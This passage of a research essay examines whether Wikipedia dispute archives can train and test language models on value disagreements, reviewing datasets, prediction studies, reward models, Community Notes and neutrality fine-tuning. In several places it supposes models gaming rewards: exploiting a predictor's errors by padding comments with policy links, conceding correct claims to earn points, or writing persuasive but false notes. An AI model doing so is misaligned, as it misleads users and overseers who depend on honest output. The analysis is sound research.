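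Mentions of "WP", the prefix that editors use when they link to a policy, were also associated with escalation. The researchers suggest that this may reflect "wiki-lawyering", or using rules as weapons. But mentions of "NPOV" were strongly associated with disputes that did not escalate, so citing rules may not be a problem in general. Closers give more weight to arguments based on policy, so citing policy could help an editor win a request for comment but also make a talk-page dispute more likely to need a mediator. The same comment could therefore be a good example for a model trained on closers' decisions and a bad one for a model trained on escalation.

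### A ladder of rebuttals

*How to disagree well* (de Kock, Stafford and Vlachos, 2022) describes the WikiTactics dataset, which has much more detail on far fewer disputes. A professional annotator labelled 3,865 comments from 213 WikiDisputes conversations, about half of which were escalated. The labels for rebuttals follow a ranked scale adapted from an essay by Paul Graham that Wikipedia recommends to its editors. Name-calling is at level 0, attacks on someone's credibility are at level 1, counterarguments are at level 5, and refuting the other person's central point is at level 7, the highest. Separate labels cover cooperative moves such as asking a question or suggesting a compromise.

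Disputes with a higher average level on the ladder were less likely to escalate, but the correlation was only −0.19. As a rough guide, squaring the correlation implies that the average level accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in escalation. Escalation may also affect the level, since people in a hopeless argument tend to become ruder. Good and bad behaviour often appeared together. The most common combination of labels in a single comment was an attack on credibility and a counterargument.

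One dispute was about whether the article on fenugreek should call it "a herb" or "an herb". One editor argued that policy required "a herb", the form used in an early version of the article. The other called the argument a waste of time and eventually told the first editor to walk away, but added, "You will do as you will." The first editor later wrote that no one else had joined in, then changed the article to "a herb". If this editor was right about the policy, the result is consistent with the better argument winning, but it is equally consistent with the other editor giving up from exhaustion.

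WikiTactics can help a little here because it labels conceding a point separately from bailing out of a conversation. A researcher could use these labels to distinguish some of the editors who changed their minds from those who gave up, but an editor who leaves without a word gets neither label.

### Deletion debates

By far the largest collections of outcomes come from deletion discussions. Elijah Mayfield and Alan Black released a corpus of about 400,000 discussions in 2019 and trained a model to forecast the result as each new comment arrived. *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) added a second collection that covers other languages and some of Wikipedia's sister projects. It includes 18,528 discussions from English Wikipedia, 3,274 from the Spanish edition, 392 from the Greek, and 355,428 from Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained database.

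They kept up to eight possible outcomes, including "merge" and "no consensus", while earlier work used only "keep" and "delete". This made prediction much harder. The best of their conventionally trained models had an F1 score of 0.58 on English Wikipedia. F1 combines how often a model's answers are right with how many of the real cases it finds. A lighter method that needed only 100 labelled examples reached 0.65.

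"No consensus" was among the hardest outcomes to predict. The model's guesses for these debates were split almost evenly between "no consensus", "keep" and "delete". This is a problem for studying values, because people often disagree most deeply in debates where neither side prevails. Excluding these debates makes the dataset less useful, even though it improves the scores.

| Dataset | Size | Label | What could produce the label |
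|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Cardie | 3,609 disputes and 3,609 other discussions | Editors tagged it as a dispute, or did not | Someone wanted outside opinions |
| Requests for comment (Im) | 7,316 requests | Closed formally, ended informally or went stale | A closer's interest, the participants' experience, obvious agreement |
| WikiDisputes (De Kock and Vlachos) | 7,425 disputes without mediation, 201 with it | Escalated or not | Acceptance, exhaustion, not knowing about mediation |
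| WikiTactics (de Kock and colleagues) | 213 disputes | Escalated or not, plus the tactics in each comment | As for WikiDisputes |
| Mayfield and Black's deletion corpus | About 400,000 debates | Usually reduced to kept or deleted | Better argument, majority, default rule |
| Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke | 18,528 debates on English Wikipedia, plus other sites and languages | Up to eight outcomes | As above, but "no consensus" has its own label |

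### What word counts can predict

Zhou, Farag and Vlachos (2024) compare these labels in *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment*. They tried to predict whether the article survived in each of 1,000 debates from the deletion corpus, and whether each of the 213 disputes in WikiTactics escalated.

The researchers tested several kinds of predictor. The simplest counted how often each word appeared in a discussion and ignored word order. Another was GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which read the discussion and predicted the outcome as a number. For their own method, they had the slightly older GPT-4 label features of each comment, such as its politeness, sentiment and tactics. They then combined each feature's average and its trend over the discussion with simple word-based measures in a weighted sum.

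The main measure was AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen surviving article a higher score than a randomly chosen article that editors deleted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

| Predictor | Kept or deleted | Escalated or not |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.883 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.909 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o, twenty examples | 0.768 | 0.520 |
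| Sentiment, politeness and other features of tone | 0.907 | 0.612 |
| One score for overall argument quality | 0.526 | 0.657 |
| All features together | 0.921 | 0.708 |

A program that only counts words does almost as well as GPT-4o on deletions. It can't follow an argument, since it can't distinguish "the sources are reliable, not trivial" from "the sources are trivial, not reliable", but it still put the right article ahead 88 per cent of the time. This comparison slightly understates GPT-4o's advantage, because GPT-4o did clearly better on a second measure that concentrates on the minority of articles that survived (0.855 against 0.698). The researchers point out that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of these debates, but the word-counting program had not seen them before, so high scores on this task are possible without memorisation.

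GPT-4 gave each discussion a single mark for the average quality of all its arguments, so the 0.526 can't show that good arguments are unimportant in deletion debates. Suppose two debates each get 8 out of 10, but the best arguments favor keeping the article in one and deleting it in the other. If closers always followed the better argument, they would keep one article and delete the other, and the identical marks wouldn't help predict which. A fairer test would mark each side separately and use the difference.

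Escalation has no sides in this sense, and the same score predicted it better than GPT-4o did directly. Discussions with better arguments were less likely to end up in mediation. GPT-4's marks were fairly sensible, since a human who compared 100 pairs of discussions agreed with them 81 per cent of the time on which had the better arguments.

GPT-4o did worse when the researchers first showed it twenty solved examples, which is odd if models can learn from past outcomes. The researchers suggest that the long examples distracted the model or strained its ability to handle long texts. On deletions, GPT-4o scored 0.907 with five examples, practically the same as with none, and its score dropped sharply between ten and twenty. On escalation, a single example lowered its score to 0.548. The researchers ran each version with examples only once, so these results probably reflect how one 2024 model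 handled long prompts more than what models can learn from dispute records.

### Why deletion outcomes are easy to predict

Most participants in a deletion debate state the outcome they want. Zhou and colleagues say that administrators typically follow the majority and keep the article by default when there is no clear consensus. If this is right, a model can predict outcomes well by identifying each participant's position and counting them.

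Hiding the bold recommendations doesn't prevent this. Zhou and colleagues print an example in which "VOTE" replaces each recommendation, but one editor still writes that the article "should be kept" and another calls it "clearly encyclopedic". Even when a comment has no such phrase, its tone often shows which outcome the writer favors. Averaging the sentiment of every comment therefore gives a rough count of the editors on each side, and negative sentiment was by far the most important feature in Zhou and colleagues' deletion model.

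A program can identify the majority position very accurately even if it misreads some of the comments. Suppose nine editors all want to delete an article, and the program reads each comment's position correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. It will get at least five of the nine right, and so identify the majority, about 98 per cent of the time.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke tested the effect of hiding the recommendations. On English Wikipedia, the score of their best conventional model fell from 0.58 to 0.52. In Spanish, one model's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.85, perhaps because Spanish editors state their positions more explicitly in the rest of the comment. In Greek, which had far fewer debates to learn from, the best score fell from 0.81 to 0.60. The recommendations help, but the rest of the text contains much of the same information.

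This evidence does not prove that closers merely count recommendations. If editors usually recognise a good argument and side with it, the majority will usually have the better argument, and a poll will predict the decisions of even a conscientious closer. The informative cases are those where the majority and the better argument differ, such as the 2023 debate in which the closer discounted many "keep" recommendations but kept the article because of new sources. Suppose the outcome matches the majority in 900 debates out of 1,000. A model that only counts recommendations will score 90 per cent, so only the other 100 debates can show whether a model weighs arguments. Some of those outcomes will be defaults or mistakes, so a researcher would need to read the closing statements as well.

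The second premise is therefore only partly right for deletion debates. Their outcomes are good evidence of what most participants wanted, which is useful for forecasting Wikipedia's decisions. But they need a lot of sorting before they can be used as evidence of who argued better.

### Newer models

GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) recently tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 250 deletion discussions. For each discussion, the researchers wrote one claim giving the true outcome and one giving a false outcome, and the model had to say whether each claim was true. It was right 97.4 per cent of the time. This accuracy isn't directly comparable with an AUROC of 0.909, but it clearly leaves little room for improvement.

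The same model did much worse on five other collections of arguments. It was right 77 per cent of the time about who won cases at the US Supreme Court and 68 per cent about whether a reply on the forum ChangeMyView had changed someone's mind. For formal debates won by the side that gained more audience support, it was right 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. Wikipedia editors announce their verdicts partway through the argument, which judges and audience members don't usually do.

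Han and colleagues removed announcements of results, including voting results, from all of these texts, but they do not report whether they also hid the individual "keep" and "delete" recommendations. If they left those in, the 97.4 per cent score may mostly measure a 2026 model's ability to read and count them. The researchers' own method builds an argument from each speaker's comments and calculates how the arguments support or attack the claim. It scored 97.8 per cent on deletions, two more correct answers out of 500. With scores this high, ordinary deletion debates can hardly distinguish a model that weighs arguments well from one that doesn't.

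They did not test escalation, and GPT-4o's 0.644 from 2024 is a poor guide to what current models could do. But even a better model would be scored against a noisy label. De Kock and Vlachos agreed with the escalation label in 25 of the 35 conversations they checked, or 71 per cent, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 55 to 84 per cent because the sample is so small. A model that judged constructiveness exactly as they did would therefore appear to be wrong in more than a quarter of such cases. To score much higher, it would have to predict which editors ask for a mediator.

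## Turning dispute records into training signals

The third premise, that training can extract something from dispute records, is true in a weak sense, since a program that only counts words can learn to predict the outcomes of deletion debates. It is less clear what training extracts. A *training signal* is whatever determines which outputs become more likely during training, and a single debate can supply several conflicting ones. A developer could train a model to continue the argument, to write what the closer wrote, to prefer the wording that survived, to get the result right or to behave like the most constructive editors.

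### Pretraining on talk pages

The easiest option is to include talk pages in a model's pretraining data. At least one large public corpus already includes them. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text that includes the Wikimedia Foundation's English-language wikis and their talk pages as of March 2025. After filtering, the wikis supplied 57.4 gigabytes. The researchers repeated this text six times in the mixture they used to train their own models, which made it 8.6 per cent of the total, or about 86 billion tokens. They don't report how much of that was talk pages.

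Other corpora may contain far less, since the standard dataset that Johnson and colleagues described covers only articles.

Kandpal and colleagues kept only the latest version of each page. Most old discussions survive this, because editors usually move them to archive pages, but the competing versions of the articles are lost. The training data could include all fourteen editors' arguments about "far-right" but not the sentence they disputed, unless someone quoted it.

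The order of the text is also a problem. Wikipedia's closers usually put the result at the top of a finished discussion, so the model would read "no consensus" first and learn to predict the arguments from the result. Moving the closing statement to the end would train it to predict the result from the arguments, which is what a developer would want.

Even with the text in the right order, pretraining doesn't teach the model to favor arguing well. The model learns to follow some kinds of comments with a careful reading of the sources and other kinds with an insult.

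What models learn this way may not last through later training. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) had four leading models write the next comment in real talk-page discussions in five languages, each time playing the editor who wrote the original. The models produced too few negative or extreme comments and too many references and suggestions. Showing a model five to twenty of the editor's earlier comments worked better than describing the editor, but the models were still too agreeable overall. The researchers withheld the models' names, so nobody can check what was in their pretraining data. My best guess is that the later training that makes models pleasant assistants caused this, though the experiment didn't test it.

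### Imitating closers

A model could also be trained to imitate closing statements, which are more selective. The input would be a discussion and the output would be the closer's statement, with some 4,000 formal closures of requests for comment as examples. Of the five conversions, this is the closest to what a mediator does. A good closing statement sets out each side's case, names the relevant rules and records any agreement between people who otherwise disagree, such as the agreement to attribute the "far-right" label.

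However, fine-tuning normally weights every token equally, and very few tokens state the decision. Suppose a closing statement has 200 tokens, one of which states the decision. Raising the model's probability for that token from 50 to 90 per cent lowers the total loss by ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. Raising its probability for each of the other 199 from 50 to 51 per cent lowers the loss by about 3.9. A tiny improvement in predicting the closer's wording therefore lowers the loss more than six times as much as a large improvement in predicting the decision. A developer can correct for this by giving the decision extra weight.

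Omissions from the closing statements are harder to correct for. A closer who mostly counted heads has an incentive to describe the result in terms of policy, so a model might learn to write a policy justification for whichever side had more people. The training data would also include few of the long, bitter disputes that closers avoid.

Imitation is also limited because the model never sees a worse answer to compare with the good one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compares imitating good answers with learning from pairs of better and worse ones. The two methods did about equally well when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. Learning from pairs did far better when answers could only be ranked as better or worse, as with summaries of an article. Wordings for a contested sentence are usually better or worse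 rather than right or wrong.

### Preference pairs from edits

Wikipedia has an enormous supply of paired texts, because every edit creates a before and an after version. *WETBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, used keywords such as "NPOV" and "neutral" to find 2.3 million revisions on English Wikipedia, and extracted 286,626 pairs of sentences from before and after the edit. *It's All Relative* (2023) uses the same idea on whole articles, treating the version before a neutrality edit as the more biased one.

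This treats an edit as a preference for the new text. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) makes a similar assumption about people who correct machine translations, where it is easy to defend because the corrector is fixing mistakes and nobody is undoing the corrections. In an edit war, each side "corrects" the other. The *WETBench* pairs include reverts, so if both editors cite neutrality, the same two sentences could appear twice in opposite orders. *RewriteLM* (2023), a project that trained a model to rewrite text, avoids this by removing edits whose summaries contain words such as "revert" or "vandalism". That makes sense for teaching good prose, but it also removes many of the open disagreements.

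A sentence's survival in a Wikipedia article is a doubtful sign of its quality. The sentence may last for years because it is fair, because few people read the article, or because its defender is more patient than the editors who object to it.

Suppose a developer accepts these problems and trains a reward model on the pairs. If *r(a)* is the score it gives to text *a*, the formula for reward models given earlier becomes

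P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r(a)* − *r(b)*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

Training lowers the loss, which for one pair is −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)). The loss is large when the model scores the loser higher and close to zero when it scores the winner much higher.

In the invented dispute, let *a* be "a far-right political party", let *b* be "a political party", and let *d* be the gap *r(a)* − *r(b)*. If a share *q* of the editors prefer *a*, the average loss is

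L(*d*) = −*q* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *q*) log(1 − σ(*d*)).

The slope of this curve is σ(*d*) − *q*, so the loss is lowest where σ(*d*) = *q*, or *d* = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). With nine of the fourteen editors in favour, the best gap is ln(9/5), or about 0.59. At that gap, the reward model's probability that *a* is preferred is 9/14, or about 64 per cent, which matches the editors' split.

A *hard label* would record only that the majority preferred *a*, which sets *q* to 1. The slope is then σ(*d*) − 1, which is negative for every finite gap, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Developers limit this in practice by stopping training early or penalising extreme scores, but training on the hard label still pushes the model towards complete certainty about a sentence that five of the fourteen editors rejected. Under the soft label, a gap of 5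 would give a loss of 1.79, compared with 0.65 at the best gap.

The soft label is clearly better, but neither label captures what the closer found, because both compare *a* with *b* and the editors agreed on a third sentence, *c*, which attributes the disputed label to named sources. Nothing in the data determines *r(c)*, so the reward model will score *c* based on whatever it has learned from other disputes.

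Adding *c* to the comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all fourteen editors rank *c* second, behind their own side's wording. Nine then prefer *a* to *c*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *b*. The scores that best fit these three results put *c* in the middle, about 0.40 below *a* and 0.40 above *b*. The majority's wording still comes first, because the comparisons record which wording editors prefer, not which wordings they could accept.

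The article's history also shows that *c* eventually replaced *b*, but it would look the same if nine editors had forced *c* on the other five.

### Rewards for outcomes

A developer could also base the reward directly on the recorded result. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) notes that rewarding answers that a program can check has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Here, the model would read a discussion without its ending, state the result and earn a point if its answer matched the closer's.

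Rewarding correct guesses teaches a model to predict the outcomes of Wikipedia disputes. It also encourages overconfidence, because the model earns the most points by naming the most likely result, even when its chance is only 51 per cent. Rewarding the probability that the model gave to the actual result, on a suitable scale, would fix the overconfidence problem.

The rewards would be more reliable for some outcomes than for others. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke found that debates ending in deletion are easier to predict, so those would give a model its clearest training signal. Wikipedia also keeps an article by default when editors can't reach a consensus, so a model trained only on the labels "kept" and "deleted" would get the same reward for recognising a successful defence of an article as for recognising a stalemate.

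A more ambitious version would have the model write its own comments or proposed wordings, and reward it when they prevail. The archive can't supply this reward because it only records what happened to text that editors wrote. The developer would need a second model to predict how the new text would have fared, and the first model would then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes, for example by filling its comments with links to policy.

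A more basic objection is that rewarding a model for winning disputes would train it to be an advocate, even if the predictor were perfect. Someone who wants help with a disagreement may well want an advocate, but arguing for one side is a different job from helping both.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* applies a similar method to research papers. It treats citations as the community's feedback and uses them to build pairs of preferred and less preferred papers. Citation counts are a little like the survival of edits, since both depend on visibility as well as merit.

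### Rewards for conduct

Since dispute outcomes are mixed evidence, a developer might ignore who won and reward good behaviour. The developer could use the WikiTactics labels, which mark moves such as conceding a point or proposing a compromise, to train a model to recognise these moves in new comments, then use that model's scores as the reward.

The first difficulty is deciding which behaviour counts as good. *WikiTalkEdit* (Jaidka, Ceolin and colleagues, 2021) studied short exchanges in which one editor posted a comment, another replied and the first responded. It used lists of emotional words to measure whether the first editor's language became more positive, and also recorded whether that editor changed the article within a week. Replies that offered evidence, criticism or references to Wikipedia's norms were more likely to lead to an edit but less likely to lead to a positive response.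 The two outcomes were practically uncorrelated (0.01), and the politeness of the reply was unrelated to either.

Rewarding a model for pleasing people would therefore train it differently from rewarding it for getting them to act. Neither reward quite measures whether a dispute was resolved. The researchers counted any edit to the article as action, including one that made the disagreement worse.

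When a human editor concedes a point, the concession is decent evidence of an open mind because the editor usually loses something by making it, but a model can concede everything without losing anything. If concessions earn rewards, the model may abandon correct claims as readily as mistaken ones, and it can easily learn to say "you make a fair point."

Compromises have the same weakness. Suppose one editor has good sources saying that a battle killed 200 people, and another insists without any source that it killed 2,000. A reward for compromise would favour 1,100, which nobody has any reason to believe. Developers could reward a concession or compromise only when the arguments justify it, but then something would have to judge the arguments, which is one of the main skills they hoped models would learn from the archive.

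Models probably don't need much training in politeness, because the ones Fucci and colleagues tested already made more suggestions and fewer harsh comments than human editors do.

### What opposed groups both accept

The invented dispute needs a reward that ranks the attributed sentence first because both sides accept it. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, selects notes in a similar way. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful.

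The system works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone. For user *u* and note *n*, it predicts

rating = μ + *i_u* + *i_n* + *f_u* × *f_n*.

Here μ is the general tendency to give good ratings, and *i_u* is how generous this user is. The factors *f_u* and *f_n* place the user and the note on a single line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The note's score is *i_n*, its appeal after allowing for viewpoint. *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the system's original name, describes a version in which a note counted as helpful if its score was at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it was −0.08 or lower.

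Suppose the fourteen editors rate each sentence 1 for helpful or 0 for unhelpful. The nine are at +1 on the line and the five at −1, μ is 0.5, and everyone is equally generous. We ignore the small penalties that keep the numbers from growing too large. The editors all agree about the attributed sentence and split over the others.

| Sentence | Share rating it helpful | Viewpoint factor *f_n* | Score *i_n* |
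|---|---|---|---|
| "a far-right political party" | 64% | 0.5 | 0 |
| "a political party" | 36% | −0.5 | 0 |
| The label, attributed to named sources | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the attributed sentence passes. "Far-right" scores 0 because editors' viewpoints fully explain their support for it, and it would still score 0 if ninety editors favoured it and ten opposed it. This is the main difference between this method and rewarding the majority.

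The result depends on how much people like the compromise. Community Notes also has a "somewhat helpful" rating, worth 0.5. If all fourteen chose that rating for the attributed sentence, its score would fall to 0, the same as for the sentences that divided them. The method can therefore miss texts that both sides tolerate but don't like.

Applying this to Wikipedia would require knowing where editors stand. A developer could estimate this from the sides editors took in many earlier discussions, treating their bolded recommendations as ratings. The data would be sparse, since the average request for comment attracts about twelve people. The largest divide among editors might also have little to do with values. In deletion debates, it could easily be between those who like to keep articles and those who like to delete them, and a text that pleased both groups might still offend one side of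 a moral dispute.

Community Notes itself has a version of this problem. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the rating model to 212.9 million public ratings and found that a single spectrum of viewpoints was not enough. The largest divide was between left and right, and a second, largely separate one seemed to reflect trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those near the middle of the second divide, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from the middle. The researchers acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. Still, a reward based on agreement between opponents depends on how the developer defines opponents.

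*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes using these ratings to train models that write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft, then combine the predictions into an expected *i_n* to use as the reward. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones appeared.

They identified two main ways this could go wrong. A model might learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are false, if raters can't tell the difference. Or it might settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. To prevent this, they suggested also rewarding notes that try something new.

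X now uses a similar system called Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that it uses a standard Grok model alongside a version with extra training on Community Notes data. In June 2026, Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that contributors rated helpful enough to show.

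These figures are good evidence that a system built around community ratings can write notes that opposed groups accept. They don't show how much the extra training contributed, because the system also chooses promising posts, filters its drafts and deletes notes with poor early ratings. Also, most notes correct or add to a factual claim. Two people who disagree about immigration can both appreciate learning that a photograph is ten years old, but this doesn't resolve their disagreement.

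### Google's neutrality training

Google researchers built a dataset on contested questions without using dispute records. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim et al., 2025) describes the dataset's 300 newly written items, which cover 89 topics that divide Americans, such as the death penalty and the legal drinking age. Each item has a question, an answer, a neutrality rating from 0 to 5 and links to sources.

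Four writers with different backgrounds read Wikipedia's neutrality policy, wrote the answers and criticised one another's drafts, usually over one to three rounds. Three neutral first drafts took an hour or two to research and write. The writers also produced deliberately slanted answers, which they found much quicker and rather enjoyable to write. Three to five people rated each answer, and 172 of the 300 averaged at least 3, the threshold for neutrality.

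Unlike Wikipedia, the researchers did not rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, so a widespread moral belief could appear on an equal footing with a peer-reviewed study. They wanted readers to understand why people hold a view, and they left out topics with a scientific consensus. This approach suits disputes about values better than Wikipedia's rule does, because a study can't settle whether the state may execute people. It also means the resulting model did not learn Wikipedia's version of neutrality.

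Training started from PaLM 2, an older Google model, and had three steps. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the 132 best answers. They then trained a reward model on all 300 rated answers, including the slanted ones. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model further using the reward model's scores. At each step they used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters, in this case numbering in the millions, and leaves the original ones unchanged.

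The test had 1,190 new questions, including leading ones that asked the model to take a side. The questions covered the 89 training topics and 30 others, such as nuclear energy and voter ID laws. Another Google model, Gemini 1.5, judged the answers. Its verdicts on neutrality had matched the human ones on 95 per cent of the 300 human-rated items.

| Model, given an instruction to be neutral | Neutral, training topics | Neutral, new topics | Supporting detail, training topics | Supporting detail, new topics |
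|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 without extra training | 80.56% | 79.67% | 36.85% | 30.67% |
| Fine-tuned on the best answers (LoRA) | 96.85% | 97.67% | 58.31% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on rewards (LoRA) | 98.99% | 99.33% | 84.94% | 86.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on rewards (all parameters) | 96.83% | 95.03% | 84.05% | 62.91% |

Over all the topics, adding rewards to LoRA fine-tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 97.06 to 99.08 per cent. The share with supporting detail rose from 60.25 to 85.21 per cent, and the share that avoided oversimplifying rose from 68.74 to 91.43 per cent. Most of the gain in neutrality therefore came from fine-tuning on 132 good answers, while the rewards mainly made the answers more detailed and less oversimplified. Without the fine-tuning, only about 84 per cent of answers were neutral after reward training.

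The best model showed no statistically significant difference in performance between new and familiar topics. When the researchers instead changed all of the model's parameters, it did noticeably worse on new topics, especially at giving supporting detail. The best model's result is encouraging evidence that a small dataset can teach a general way of answering contested questions. But the new topics were the same sort of American controversy, and the questions followed the same ten templates. The researchers also did not test whether the model could help two people in a real argument.

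The gain in detail also warrants some caution, because the trained model still made things up and an answer can get credit for a false supporting statistic.

These results weaken the case for using Wikipedia's archives. If a developer wants balanced summaries, a few hundred carefully written examples seem to be enough, and they avoid the defaults, exhaustion and missing cases that distort Wikipedia's outcomes. To be worth using, the archives have to offer something that four careful writers can't easily invent, such as how real opponents respond to each other over several weeks.

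### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model on the outcomes of Wikipedia disputes and then measured how it handles disagreements about values. Researchers who trained models on these outcomes have mostly tested whether the models could predict the outcomes of other disputes.

An experiment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* comes closest to training on dispute records. The researchers collected about 1.4 million comparison pairs from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, along with pairs from Reddit and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They trained preference models on these pairs, then fine-tuned the models on small datasets for other tasks. Five of the seven tasks concerned ethics, such as judging whether an action was morally acceptable. With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the earlier training on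 all three sources clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters.

So judgements from a website's archive can help a model learn a moral task. However, hardly anyone defends vandalism, and the ethics tasks had accepted answers, so neither the judgements nor the tasks involved real disputes.

In the experiment, the models learned the new tasks better if they had earlier been trained only to judge whether a text was good or bad, not to rank it against another. The advantage averaged 5 percentage points with 500 pairs. The researchers suspected that a detailed ranking learned in one setting interferes in another because the model has to unlearn it. A model that had learned exactly which wordings Wikipedia's editors prefer might likewise have trouble learning to handle a family argument.

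The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A developer could train one copy of a model on disputes with their real outcomes, a second copy on the same disputes with the outcomes shuffled, and a third on a few hundred newly written examples. The developer would then test all three on value disputes from outside Wikipedia. If the copy trained on shuffled outcomes did as well as the one trained on real outcomes, the model would have learned from the discussions but not from how they ended.

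## Testing whether models apply Wikipedia's neutrality rule as editors do

A developer would need a good test to compare the three copies in that experiment. The fourth premise was that tests built on dispute records measure the right skill. The easiest of these tests to build treat editors' decisions as the right answers. A researcher takes a sentence that an editor changed to make it more neutral, then checks whether a model also labels it biased or would change it in the same way.

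### The Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus

Most of this testing relies on the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, a collection of sentences from before and after edits made for neutrality. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019, *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*) built it from 423,823 revisions made from 2004 to 2019 in which the editor had given neutrality as a reason. They removed revisions that changed more than one sentence, altered only a few characters or more than half the words, fixed spelling or grammar, or added references or links. This left about 180,000 pairs, each with a "biased" sentence and the editor's "neutral" replacement. The corpus also has 385,639 neutral sentences, which editors left unchanged when they edited an adjacent sentence.

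The researchers sorted 500 of the pairs by hand. In 58 per cent, the original wording was loaded. For example, an editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on" in a sentence about a video game. In 25 per cent, the wording made a claim sound more or less believable than it should, and in 12 per cent it assumed something about a group, such as that programmers are men. The other 6 per cent were unrelated to neutrality.

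These filters made the pairs cleaner, but they also removed almost all edits concerning due weight. An editor who thinks an article neglects one side will usually add several sentences or cite new sources, and the researchers discarded both kinds of edit. Johnson and colleagues consider due weight just as important as tone but often much harder to assess, and note that most quantitative research on Wikipedia's neutrality covers only tone. A program can look for loaded words in a single sentence, but to judge due weight it would have to compare the whole article with what reliable sources have published.

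The filters also don't check whether other editors accepted the change, so an edit war can put the same two sentences into the corpus in opposite orders, as it can in *WETBench*. Even an edit that nobody contests may be debatable. In one pair, an editor changed "holy" to "personal" in the sentence "Marriage is a holy union of individuals", which removes a religious judgement but arguably adds a secular one.

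### Spotting biased wording

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the corpus to test whether general-purpose models can apply the neutrality rule without special training. They took 300 sentences, half from before a neutrality edit and half from after one, and asked GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral Medium to label each as biased or neutral, a task on which random guessing would be right about half the time.

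The researchers tried three definitions of neutrality. The shortest was only an instruction to act like an expert encyclopedia editor. Another listed five principles from Wikipedia's policy, such as not stating opinions as facts, and the last covered only the kinds of biased wording found in the corpus. They ran each version with and without ten labelled examples on the same topic. With three models, this made 18 combinations and 5,358 usable answers.

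Mean accuracy was 58 per cent, with GPT-4 averaging 61 per cent and ChatGPT 3.5 averaging 55. The best combination, GPT-4 with the five principles and no examples, reached 63 per cent, but none of the models did significantly better with one prompt than with another. The researchers also had GPT-4 write explanations for labelled examples and then use them as a guide. This method reached 64 per cent, but it was tested on only about 90 sentences, too few for a one-point difference to be meaningful.

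The models also made opposite mistakes. ChatGPT 3.5 called 83 per cent of the sentences biased when it had no examples, and 59 per cent when it had them. Mistral Medium too often called biased sentences neutral, while GPT-4's errors were about evenly split between the two kinds. Developers who used different models to screen articles would therefore get very different lists of problems, even with the same written rule.

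Most sentences were either easy for nearly all the models and prompts or hard for nearly all of them. The easy biased sentences tended to contain a giveaway word such as "brilliant". One hard sentence said that people "can see far over the great plains of illinois" on a clear day. An editor had changed it to make it more neutral, but it is difficult to see what a model should have noticed.

Words that often signal bias could also mislead the models. One neutral sentence reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged it as stating an opinion as fact, even though the sentence attributed the insult to the advertisement. This is a bad mistake for a model meant to help with disagreements about values, because attribution is one of the main ways Wikipedia handles them.

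The study appeared at the ICWSM conference in May 2026, but all three models date from 2023 and early 2024. Bayer and Bri call ChatGPT 3.5 "by now rather dated" in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, a review for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. The percentages are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026, but the method and its problems are still relevant.

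### Rewriting biased sentences

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rewrite 200 biased sentences. In half of the runs it rewrote the sentence directly, and in the other half it critiqued the sentence before revising it. They tried both methods with and without an instruction to change as few words as possible.

They compared the words GPT-4 removed with those the editor removed. *Recall* is the share of the editor's removals that GPT-4 also made, and *precision* is the share of GPT-4's removals that the editor also made.

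| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Critique first | 89% | 29% |
| Critique first, told to change little | 82% | 36% |
| Direct rewrite | 77% | 37% |
| Direct rewrite, told to change little | 67% | 47% |
| Average | 79% | 37% |

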